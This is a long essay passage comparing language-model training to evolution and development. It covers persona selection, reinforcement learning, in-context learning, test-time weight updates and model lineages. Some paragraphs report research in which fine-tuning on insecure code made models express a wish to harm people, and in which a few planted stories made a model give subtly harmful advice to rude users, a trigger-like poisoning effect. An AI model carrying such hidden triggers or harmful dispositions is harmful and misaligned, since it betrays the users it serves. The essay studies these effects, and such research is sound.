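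The team then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to introduce itself as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. It still knew the answers, since the questions were the same, but it had become a character who refused to give them. Training on label B had the reverse effect, with Bob taking over. The same thing happened with 20 characters, each of whom answered questions under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F left only the character who answered exactly those three.

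A further experiment shows why the starting shares matter. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. The team then trained the model on questions from 2025, for which the 2025 and 2026 characters both earned full reward. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay at three to one, giving the 2025 character 75% of the total. It ended with 81%. The ordinary gradient predicts a difference in this direction, but the shares after fine-tuning may not have matched the examples exactly, so the starting ratio may not have been exactly three to one.

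In these experiments, training mostly changes which character appears and leaves the characters themselves alone, so the change is variational. But the researchers had put the characters there and named them to tell them apart. In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed that something similar happens in ordinary models. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many kinds of people and characters in its texts, much as a novelist learns to write different people. Later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to, and refines it.

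The proposal explains some odd results. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people. Others fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s. Both results make sense if the model is working out what sort of character would behave that way, but they make little sense if training only teaches the behaviour in the examples. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code didn't produce this wish, since a helpful character would write it on request.

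Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They also compare it to evolution, which adapted the forelimb bones of a common ancestor for different uses in different vertebrates. Both comparisons describe the same stage of the same model's training. The first is about how the Assistant learns from its examples, and the second is about the reuse of mechanisms the model already had.

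In a strict version of the proposal, later training is a kind of belief revision. The model has many hypotheses about who is speaking, and each training example makes some more probable and others less, as with the hypotheses about the coin in Frank's law. Marks and colleagues consider this version too strong. In one test, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. The pretrained model behind it had no such preference. Later training had therefore changed more than the choice of character for the Assistant's replies.

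If later training selects characters, the traits that make them up should already exist before it begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) checked when four traits appear in OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights and public checkpoints. For each trait, they had a checkpoint continue text about a character with the trait and text about a character with the opposite trait, then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait.

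This worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The "evil" direction reached full strength early, while the humour direction had barely appeared by the end. Directions from early checkpoints still worked in the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that researchers could detect emotion as accurately inside pretrained models as inside those with further training.

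These results show that later training can build on material formed earlier. They don't show that it selects among existing characters, because a new character made from existing parts would pass the same tests. The parts also change during pretraining. The earliest trait directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Some inherited differences may not show until later training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) built desired values into a model's pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after both models went through later training. This resembles what geneticists call cryptic variation, inherited differences that have no visible effect until conditions change.

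The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) are harder to explain by selection. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model fine-tuned only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The stories contained no AI and gave the model no direct evidence about what kind of character its Assistant was.

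Another set of stories gave the characters pointless quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees, and dismissive ones talked about crows. The assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. It took more from characters who resembled it, even when the resemblance was in details that nobody had trained into it, such as an association with a leading university. But no type of person in ordinary text responds to "don't" by mentioning bees, so training can't have selected a character who already did and must have given an existing character a new trait. Marks and colleagues allow for this when they say that later training refines the Assistant, but refinement is transformational change, and their model is named only for selection.

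### Amplifying or creating

Reinforcement learning makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

One way to test whether reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability or creates a new one is to give the original model many tries. If the original solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raises its success rate to 90% would then be amplifying an ability the model already had. Yue and colleagues (2025) made this comparison and found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but the originals caught up and often overtook them when both had enough tries. The training had made good answers more common but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.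 Barzdukas and colleagues see this as closely related to their own account, in which training promotes one existing way of behaving at the expense of others.

Other results suggest the opposite. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that, after much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries it had. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, but also one in which language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that resembled nothing common in their pretraining. Reinforcement learning can certainly create abilities when there is nothing to amplify, since networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on human games.

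The findings conflict less than they seem to. Yue's team measured the effects of reinforcement learning in particular models after a limited amount of training, and the Nvidia result suggests that longer training does more. Marks and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still understood very poorly how far later training only brings out what a model can already do. They expect it to teach models more new things as developers use more of it. But such training grew a great deal during 2025, and they hadn't noticed their account getting worse at predicting models' behaviour over that year.

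Part of the dispute is about what "already present" means. The softmax never gives an answer a probability of zero, so every answer a trained model gives was possible before training. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will find the whole solution about 12% of the time. Training has amplified steps the model could already take, and the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

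B cells create new antibodies in a similar way. At the start of an infection, no cell in the body may carry the antibody that finally clears it. Each round of division favours the best existing cells, and mutation produces slightly different cells for the next round of selection. In reinforcement learning, changing the weights has the same role as mutation, because the altered network writes answers that the old one would almost never have produced.

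## Are pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning separate timescales of change?

Reinforcement learning changes the same weights as pretraining, but later and in response to a score, while in-context learning changes no weights. A model's behavior can change during pretraining, fine-tuning and a conversation, and several researchers have compared these periods to evolution, an animal's learning and a briefer process, respectively. The comparison works only if the three periods are distinct, and in an ordinary model they mostly are.

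According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, in-context learning changes only a model's activations, the intermediate results it computes from the text.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All the weights | The weights, or a small set of added ones | Activations only |
| How much data | Trillions of tokens | From a few hundred examples to many millions of scored answers | Up to about a million tokens |
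| How long it takes | Weeks or months | Minutes to months | Seconds to hours |
| What persists afterwards | The weights, until later training alters them | A new checkpoint, alongside the old one if someone keeps it | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Which copies share the result | Every copy of the model, and of any model fine-tuned from it | Every copy of the fine-tuned model | None outside that conversation |

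The rows on data and time separate the three only roughly, since a long prompt can contain more text than a small fine-tuning set. Persistence and sharing separate them more cleanly. What a model learns in context is short-lived, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that a model that adapts with its weights fixed runs no risk of catastrophic forgetting.

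### How much storage each token gets

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel compared how much storage pretraining and in-context learning use per token. His example was Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights hold 1.12 trillion bits. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.075 bits of storage per token (Patel gave 0.07).

During use, the model keeps a working memory called the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Llama 3 stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token at each of its 80 layers, for a total of 163,840 16-bit numbers, or 320 kilobytes, the figure Patel gave. This amount is about 35 million times the storage per token in pretraining.

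Karpathy "kind of" agreed that the gap matters. He compared a model's knowledge from training to a person's "hazy recollection" of a book read a year ago, and the cache to working memory. A model often gives a roughly correct answer about a book from memory, but it does much better with the chapter in its prompt.

These figures measure storage, not how much a model learns per token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds results that the model computed from that token, the text before it and its own weights. Pretraining data also repeats the same facts and phrases many times, and the weights don't need to store each repetition. The cache couldn't replace the weights for long, because after about 430,000 tokens it would take up as much memory as the whole model.

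### Between evolution and learning

Dario Amodei places each phase of a model's training between two phases of human change. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he began with the puzzle that pretraining takes far more text than a person ever sees, yet a trained model is very good at learning from a prompt of a million tokens.

In his account, people change at four speeds: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. Models change at speeds in between. Pretraining and reinforcement learning lie between evolution and on-the-spot learning, and in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. A human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts with random weights, so its training has to supply some of what people get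 from evolution. Buckman instead compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning.

Patel objected that if models learn so efficiently from a prompt, companies shouldn't need reinforcement learning to teach them individual programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that such training is meant to give models a wide variety of tasks, not to cover every program. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that list. On this account, slow learning during training matters largely because it lets the model learn quickly from a prompt.

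Patel also doubted that a prompt could replace months of experience. His video editors gradually learn his tastes and his audience's, and he saw no comparable way to help a model improve at the job. Amodei replied that a programming model reads a company's code into its context and picks up at once what might take a new employee six months. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the code serves as an external memory. If he is right, what a model learns in context can outlast the conversation in any job where the relevant knowledge is written down, because the model can read the text again in a new conversation.

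Amodei's scheme orders the phases by speed and amount of data. It makes few testable predictions, while a theory from evolutionary biology makes more.

### Water fleas, sine waves and handwritten characters

When water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* detect chemicals released by predators, they grow a protective helmet and a tail spine. Genetically identical fleas that don't detect these chemicals grow neither, which saves energy. Biologists call this ability plasticity. In theory, natural selection favours it when the environment keeps changing and reliable cues signal the coming conditions. If the environment stays the same, or the cues are unreliable, a fixed trait does better.

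*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tests whether small transformers follow the same rule. It treats in-context learning as the counterpart of plasticity, and the slow change of weights as that of evolution. In two tasks, it varies how stable the environment is and how reliable the cues are.

In one task, each prompt gave ten points on a sine wave and asked for its height at another position. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the ten heights. They controlled stability by setting how much of the wave carried over from one training step to the next:

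new settings = α × old settings + (1 − α) × random settings

where the settings are the wave's height and its starting position. If α is 1, the wave never changes, so the network can store it in its weights and ignore the prompt. If α is 0, every step brings a new wave, and only the prompt reveals what it is.

The other task gave each of the 1,623 handwritten characters in the Omniglot collection a hidden label, 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which was the same as the one the network had to label, so the network could either copy the label or recall it. Here reliability was the chance that a label in the prompt was correct, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. Stability was the chance that a character kept its label from one training step to the next.

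To find out which source a network relied on, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted its current training. If a character's label in training was 1 and the prompt gave it as 0, an answer of 0 meant that the network was using the prompt. They summarised the results as

preference for context = error against the weights' answer / (error against the weights' answer + error against the prompt's answer)

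which is close to 1 for a network that follows the prompt and close to 0 for one that follows its weights. In all they trained 273 combinations of settings three times each, or 819 networks, for 50,000 steps.

The results mostly fitted the biological theory. In stable environments the networks relied on their weights, and they switched to doing so abruptly as stability approached its maximum. In changeable environments with reliable cues, they relied on the prompt. In the character task, cue reliability mattered most unless labels had at least a 97.5% chance of keeping their value at each step. Even at that threshold, a label lasts 40 steps on average, and the network is asked about a given character only about three times in that period.

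In the sine-wave task, the more stable environments were also more uniform. Mixing the old settings with random ones averages them, so the waves become more alike as α rises. At α = 0.8, the settings vary only a third as much as at α = 0, and a network that memorised one average wave would already be fairly accurate. The character task doesn't have this problem, because its labels remain an even mix of 0s and 1s however slowly they change.

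One result went against the theory. The networks in the character task still relied on the prompt when its labels were always correct and never changed, although biologists would expect a fixed trait, here memorised labels, to be favoured under those conditions. An animal needs resources to maintain the ability to sense and respond. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to learn.

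### Which strategy comes first

The networks also changed strategy during training, in opposite directions in the two tasks. In the character task, when labels were fixed and cues were imperfect, networks first used the prompt and then gradually shifted to their weights. In the sine-wave task with α at 0.8, they first used their weights and later learned to use the prompt.

Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured this by adding up a network's losses over a whole run in an environment that strongly favoured one strategy, so a strategy learned quickly had a low total. Matching a character to one in the prompt was easier to learn than memorising the labels. In the wave task, memorising one curve was easier than learning to fit a new curve to every prompt. The networks learned the easier strategy first in both tasks. When the researchers cut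 the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made memorising much easier, the order reversed, and the networks relied first on their weights and later on the prompt.

They compare the shift from prompt to weights with genetic assimilation, which the biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies. A heat shock to the pupae made some flies develop wings without the usual cross-veins. Waddington bred only from those flies, and after several generations the cross-veins were missing even without the shock.

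The shift in transformers is often less complete than this. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a similar character task, in which each of 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training. They tested it with prompts that swapped the labels of two characters. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Later it gave the original ones, but only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Without it, the network did little better than chance. It therefore still depended on part of its cue, unlike Waddington's flies, which had stopped needing the heat.

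The two strategies also shared parts. Under both, second-layer heads copied a label from the prompt to the answer. Most of the change happened in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as they had before. In-context learning could emerge quickly only because the slower strategy was developing the same second-layer parts at the same time. "Coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition.

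Researchers haven't settled why in-context learning fades. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses one explanation, that in-context learning starts out more accurate than the weights for rare classes. This accounts better for why in-context learning emerges than for why it fades. Singh and colleagues prevented the loss in their own task by using the same image of a character in the question as in the prompt.

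The fading also requires a task that the network can memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a training set with about 410 million sets of classes, far too many for the weights to store, so it uses a smaller task to study the effect. Ordinary text is closer to the large set. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) followed the language model GPT-J through part of its pretraining. The model's ability to classify news stories from examples in the prompt stayed nearly the same while its weights kept changing.

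These experiments are good evidence that transformers divide their learning between fast and slow change according to what is predictable over each span, but weaker evidence that the slow change is evolution. A person makes the same division within a single lifetime when they memorize a telephone number they dial every day and look up the rest. Waddington got his result by choosing which flies bred, while each of these runs altered one network. Ku and colleagues compare only the problem that both systems solve and don't claim that the mechanisms match.

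### Is in-context learning itself gradient descent?

Karpathy suspected that in-context learning might involve gradient descent because of research in which the prompt contains pairs of numbers that lie on a line.

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the partner of 3. Gradient descent could fit a line, y = wx, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its gradient at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 1, halfway to the correct slope of 2, and the predicted partner of 3 is 3.

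An attention head can get the same number without storing any w. It compares the current item with each earlier one, then adds up what the earlier items hold, giving more weight to those that match. If a simplified head compares items by multiplying their x values, and each item holds its y value, the sum is (3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4 = 30. Scaling this by 0.1 gives 3 again. Both methods compute

prediction = η × x × Σ xᵢyᵢ

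where η is the learning rate.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that a linear self-attention head can carry out a step of gradient descent, and that small networks trained on regression problems learn weights similar to the ones that make this possible. According to the paper, this probably explains only a limited part of in-context learning. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a one-layer linear model learns to take one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that without this condition it generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that deeper linear networks combine gradient descent steps with changes to the problem that make those steps work better.

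Shen and colleagues object that these networks were trained on the same kind of problem that later appeared in their prompts, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text. The hand-built solutions also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some tables of weights to be zero, and the tables in LLaMA, an earlier model from Meta, have far fewer zeros.

They also compared the two kinds of learning directly. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, because it averages their gradients. Reordering the eight examples in LLaMA's prompt changed its answers considerably, and more than reordering did under versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same few examples also raised the probability of different words than putting them in the prompt did. After fine-tuning on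 eight news stories, it classified 42% of new ones correctly. It needed 512 stories to reach 69%, which was comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt.

This is strong evidence against the version of the claim that says reading examples is equivalent to fine-tuning on them. It doesn't rule out gradient descent on some smaller model inside LLaMA's computations. Shen and colleagues tested two likely locations for such a model and acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible one.

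A more general argument comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, who proved that the effect of a prompt on part of a transformer equals the effect of a small change in its weights. A case with single numbers shows how. Suppose attention passes on the value 2 without the prompt and 4 with it, and the next weight is 3. The result with the prompt is 3 × 4 = 12. Removing the prompt and raising the weight to 6 gives 6 × 2 = 12. The full formula is

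change in weights = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where W is the table of weights, a is attention's output without the prompt, and a′ is its output with it. With single numbers it gives 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 4 = 3, the increase from 3 to 6.

As more tokens arrive, the equivalent weights change step by step, and Dherin and colleagues show that these steps have the form of gradient descent. They concede that the form alone means little, because any sequence of additions to the weights can be written as gradient descent on a suitable loss. Their result holds even for an untrained network with random weights. It also requires a different weight change for each token the model is processing, and no computer actually makes these changes. The evidence for learning has to come from what the steps achieve. In the simplified case of fitting a line, some choices of the network's weights make the steps reduce the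 error as gradient descent would.

Research in 2026 has not settled the dispute. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like classifiers trained by gradient descent, but also like a method that only looks up the most similar examples. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extended the comparison to reinforcement learning, for prompts that show a model its earlier answers with their scores. Attention can weight those answers by their scores, as a simple reinforcement learning algorithm does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, still lists how in-context learning works as an open question.

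If language models were proven to run gradient descent on their prompts, in-context learning and pretraining would still be separate timescales, because what a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. But the comparison with animals would be weaker, because in animals the slow and fast processes of change work by different means.

### Learning to learn in a single run

As Karpathy pointed out, pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the ability to learn. A slow outer loop changes the weights, and in a fast inner loop the model adapts to each passage as it reads. A model that has learned from the earlier tokens in a passage can predict later ones more easily, so gradient descent improves the inner loop without a separate training objective for it. The network that Singh and colleagues studied used the same second-layer heads for both kinds of learning, which makes it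 hard to trace different parts of the network to different histories.

An ordinary chatbot has something like a Weismann barrier, because what it learns in a conversation doesn't enter its weights. Developers choose to run the model this way, and they have several ways to remove the barrier.

### Updating weights during use

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested an old version of this idea on recent models. After every 128 tokens of a document, a program took one step of gradient descent on the text the model had just read. It restored the original weights at the end of the document. The weights change, as they do in fine-tuning, but the changes don't last beyond the document, which makes them temporary like the effects of in-context learning.

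In standard transformers, the method lowered the loss by 5% to 8%. One model with 1.7 billion weights improved on all 98 books in the test. Using the method with only the latest 2,048 tokens in context, it predicted text better than an unchanged copy with 32,000. The model improved by learning the author's style and vocabulary. On eight tests that required information from earlier in a long document, the updated weights recovered none of the accuracy lost by leaving that information out of the context.

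The gain was under 1% in models that replace most of their attention with linear attention. Linear attention layers store a fixed-size table of numbers and correct it as each token arrives, instead of keeping a separate record for every token. Saka concludes that these layers already do the adapting that a gradient step would add.

*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls such numbers fast weights. They change with the text, while the slow weights stay fixed during use and determine how the fast ones change. One could equally well call the fast weights activations, so the first row of the table above has no clear answer for these models.

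Several groups now train models to make good use of such updates. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses further pretraining to teach a model how to write to its fast weights. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model choose the relevant passages in a long text, then trains it on them. The models in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) were over 90% accurate at finding a password hidden in a text eight times as long as those they had trained on, but the largest had only 1.3 billion weights.

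### Moving a lesson from the prompt into the weights

Context distillation makes the result of in-context learning permanent. A developer puts information in the prompt, records how the model responds to a range of questions, and trains the model to respond the same way without that information in the prompt.

Saka compared distillation with training directly on the text of what the model should learn. After direct training on a set of facts, a model recalled 30% of them in a chat, but 80% when they were in its prompt, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by 36 to 38 points. For the distillation test, a program asked yes-or-no questions until it had identified a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Over 100 games, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 at applying the rule when it was distilled into their weights, and 0.84 and 0.88 when it was in their prompt. Distillation did not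 harm their mathematics. What a model learns on the fastest timescale can therefore pass to a slower one almost intact, if it is a rule for behaviour and the training copies the behaviour instead of the words.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) liken current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the immediate present but can't form new lasting memories. They propose a model that alternates between waking, when it takes in new text, and sleeping, when it takes in little or none. During sleep, it transfers what its fast-changing parts have learned into newly activated weights in slower parts, then practises on material it has generated.

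Behrouz and colleagues also replace the usual phases with a scale of update frequency. A part's frequency is the number of times it updates for each update of the slowest part. If fast weights change with every token and the slowest weights change once per 1,000 tokens, the fast weights have a frequency of 1,000. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes of the scale, since its attention responds to every token and its other layers never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add layers that update at intermediate rates, and they argue that a model that keeps learning has no separate training time and test time. Pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning would then be three regions of one scale.

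*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses "sleep" in a narrower sense. Before discarding old text from its working memory, the model makes several extra passes over that text to refine its fast weights. More passes made the model better at reasoning about text it could no longer see. The tests used artificial tasks, a mathematics benchmark and models of modest size. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) questions whether the same mechanism helps models trained on web text to adapt, or helps when they don't need to discard anything.

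None of this has yet changed the models most people use. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post from 27 October 2026, describes models in use as still largely static, learning nothing lasting after a fixed date. In February, Amodei had said there was a good chance that a single model would learn continually on the job within a year or two, and that longer prompts might provide much of the same benefit.

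### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026 a model made a lasting improvement to its own weights without gradient descent. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a limited number of test runs. The software blocked gradients and every standard training method. The model had to work out what was going wrong, write code to change particular weights, and compare the edited version with the original.

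Many of the model's wrong answers came from running out of space, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times. Its best edit made this less common and raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit and left the weights unchanged. Smaller versions of the model failed, as the one with 2 billion weights made no edit and those with 4 billion and 9 billion damaged themselves.

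The diagnosis took place in context, over a session of a few hours, but the resulting edit is as permanent as fine-tuning. Any copy of the edited weights has the improvement, with nothing added to its prompt. Lamarck's theory of inheritance describes this better than Weismann's. The edits don't yet build on one another, though, because every session started from the original weights.

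## Is a fine-tuned model the same individual or its parent's offspring?

Qwen3.5's successful edits to its own weights produced several altered models from one original. Ordinary fine-tuning does this all the time. Suppose a company fine-tunes one checkpoint separately for medical questions, programming and story writing, and keeps offering the original to the public. There are now four models, but it isn't obvious how many individuals there are.

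A fine-tuned model could be seen as a later stage of the original, because its weights changed in small steps under the same update rule as in pretraining. Most people would say that the network at step 100,000 of a training run is the one that existed at step 99,000. But the same original can be fine-tuned into both a medical model and a programming model. If each is the same individual as the original, they must also be the same individual as each other, although they have different weights and run separately. It seems more natural to call them the original's offspring.

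Biologists face a similar case with strawberry plants, which send out runners that root and become separate plants. Botanists can count everything that grew from one seed as a single genet, or count each rooted plant as a ramet.

Whether fine-tuning a model is development or reproduction depends on how individuals are counted, and the choice also changes the selection term in the Price equation. Suppose one base model refuses 20% of requests and another refuses 60%, an average of 40%. Developers make three separate fine-tuned models from the first and one from the second, and each refuses 10 percentage points more than its base model. The four new models refuse 30%, 30%, 30% and 70% of requests, so the average is still 40%. If they are offspring, selection lowered the average by 10 points, because the model that refused less had more offspring, and transformation raised it by 10. If they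 are four individuals that developed, three started at 20% and one at 60%, so their average rose from 30% to 40% without selection.

The two accounts can be combined, because copying a checkpoint and training the copy are separate events. Copying would be reproduction, and the training that follows would be the copy's development. The drawback is that parenthood then depends on whether engineers keep the old weights. If they overwrite them, one individual has developed, but if they save a copy first, there is a parent and a child, even when the final weights are the same in both cases.

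### What the individual could be

Philosophers who want to know which parts of an AI system, if any, could have a mind or welfare face a related question, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the individuation problem in *Where is the Mind?* One candidate is the model, which the paper defines as the abstract function fixed by an architecture and a set of weights. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model in this sense never changes. Taken literally, the definition implies that each gradient step replaces one model with another, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning could be a model's development. Development requires something that persists while the weights change, such as a training run or a file.

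Hardware is also a poor candidate for the individual, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states, and one chip may handle several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. They argue that attention gives a conversation real internal continuity. When Llama 3 processes the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it. They also take seriously two views that identify individuals by persona.

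A virtual instance ends with its conversation, and its weights normally stay fixed throughout, so it can learn in context but can't go through fine-tuning. This fits Buckman's view that a model is born at the start of a conversation.

Other proposals identify the individual with its character or lineage. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguished six coherent ways for an AI to draw its own boundaries, including around its weights, its character or its lineage. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to hold different conceptions of themselves, including one in which anything with the model's preferences counts as the model. Loi warns against treating a recognisable character as proof of identity, since a guitarist can play in David Gilmour's style without being David Gilmour. A system can also persist while its character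 changes.

| If the individual is | The three fine-tuned models are | Fine-tuning is |
|---|---|---|
| An exact set of weights | Three new individuals | Replacement of one individual by another |
| A file whose weights can change | New individuals that began as copies | Development of each copy |
| A conversation | Sources of many new individuals | Something that happens before birth |
| A character or set of preferences | The same individual wherever the character survives | Development, unless it changes the character |
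| A lineage | Parts of the same individual as the original | Growth of the lineage |

Inspecting the weights could not show which row is correct. The choice depends on what needs explaining, and explaining how a population of models changes requires units that leave descendants.

### Whole models as the units of evolution

Dalla Riva (2026) makes the best-developed case for keeping development and evolution apart. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* classes gradient descent within a training run as "developmental optimisation". In his account, the population of finished models and their lineages evolves as people copy, modify, keep using or abandon them. Rahwan and colleagues also described evolution as happening between machines, but Dalla Riva adds explicit conditions.

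Dalla Riva argues that models form a Darwinian population when they meet the conditions of heredity, variation and differential reproduction, even though no training run forms one. Heredity requires that new models take substantial structure from their parents, whether weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Variation requires that inherited modifications make lineages differ in which states of the world they can tell apart. Differential reproduction requires that lineages that perform better in use are more likely to be the basis for further models, where performance is that of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

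He tested the idea with very small transformers and a Wright–Fisher model, a standard tool of population genetics. Every generation has the same number of members, and each new member gets a random parent, with fitter parents more likely to be drawn. The inherited trait was a number between 0 and 1 in the training recipe that set how much of the training text was Lisp code with its brackets intact. Lisp is a programming language full of nested brackets. At 0, the model trained on the same code with every bracket removed.

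Fitness depended on how much better a model predicted properly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models with a trait of 0 predicted both about equally well, with a difference in loss of −0.002. The difference was 0.46 at a trait of 0.1 and 0.78 at 1. Over 25 generations, selection raised the average trait from 0.47 to 0.89, though not smoothly. In a second task, the training text could include a marker indicating whether the brackets balanced, and the average trait rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

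The selection term of the Price equation is the expected change from choosing parents. That term is always zero for a single network, but here it measures a real difference between models.

The experiment shows that training recipes respond to selection when a program picks parents by their test scores, but it doesn't show whether AI companies pick them in a similar way. Dalla Riva considers his assumptions more plausible for his small models than for the commercial market. They fail if a model's success depends heavily on which rivals exist, if users' demands change quickly, or if engineers change the goal itself. He is less worried about engineers designing their "mutations" to fix known faults or laboratories borrowing one another's methods, since both can speed up the search without changing what it favours.

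Development and evolution are also easier to separate when a model inherits a training recipe than when it is fine-tuned from its parent. Dalla Riva compares fine-tuning to a kind of reproduction and reinforcement learning from human feedback to a kind of mutation, but both consist of the sort of training steps he classes as development. He can reply that the steps develop the offspring, and that their result is a mutation only in comparison with the parent. But what a chick learns as it grows up is not a mutation, because the chick can't pass it on genetically. A fine-tuned model can pass on everything that fine-tuning changed, so the same steps count as both development and mutation.

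### What the family trees show

Models do form lineages. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Developers can derive one model from another by fine-tuning it, adding a small set of trained weights, merging it with other models, or quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a tree five generations deep. Only two of its 18 children, both fine-tuned models, had descendants of their own. Some lineages reach nearly 40 generations.

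Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child copied its parent with a few random changes, two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, while each would differ from the parent by only one set. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same direction. For example, a base model may list many languages, while its fine-tuned children list only English.

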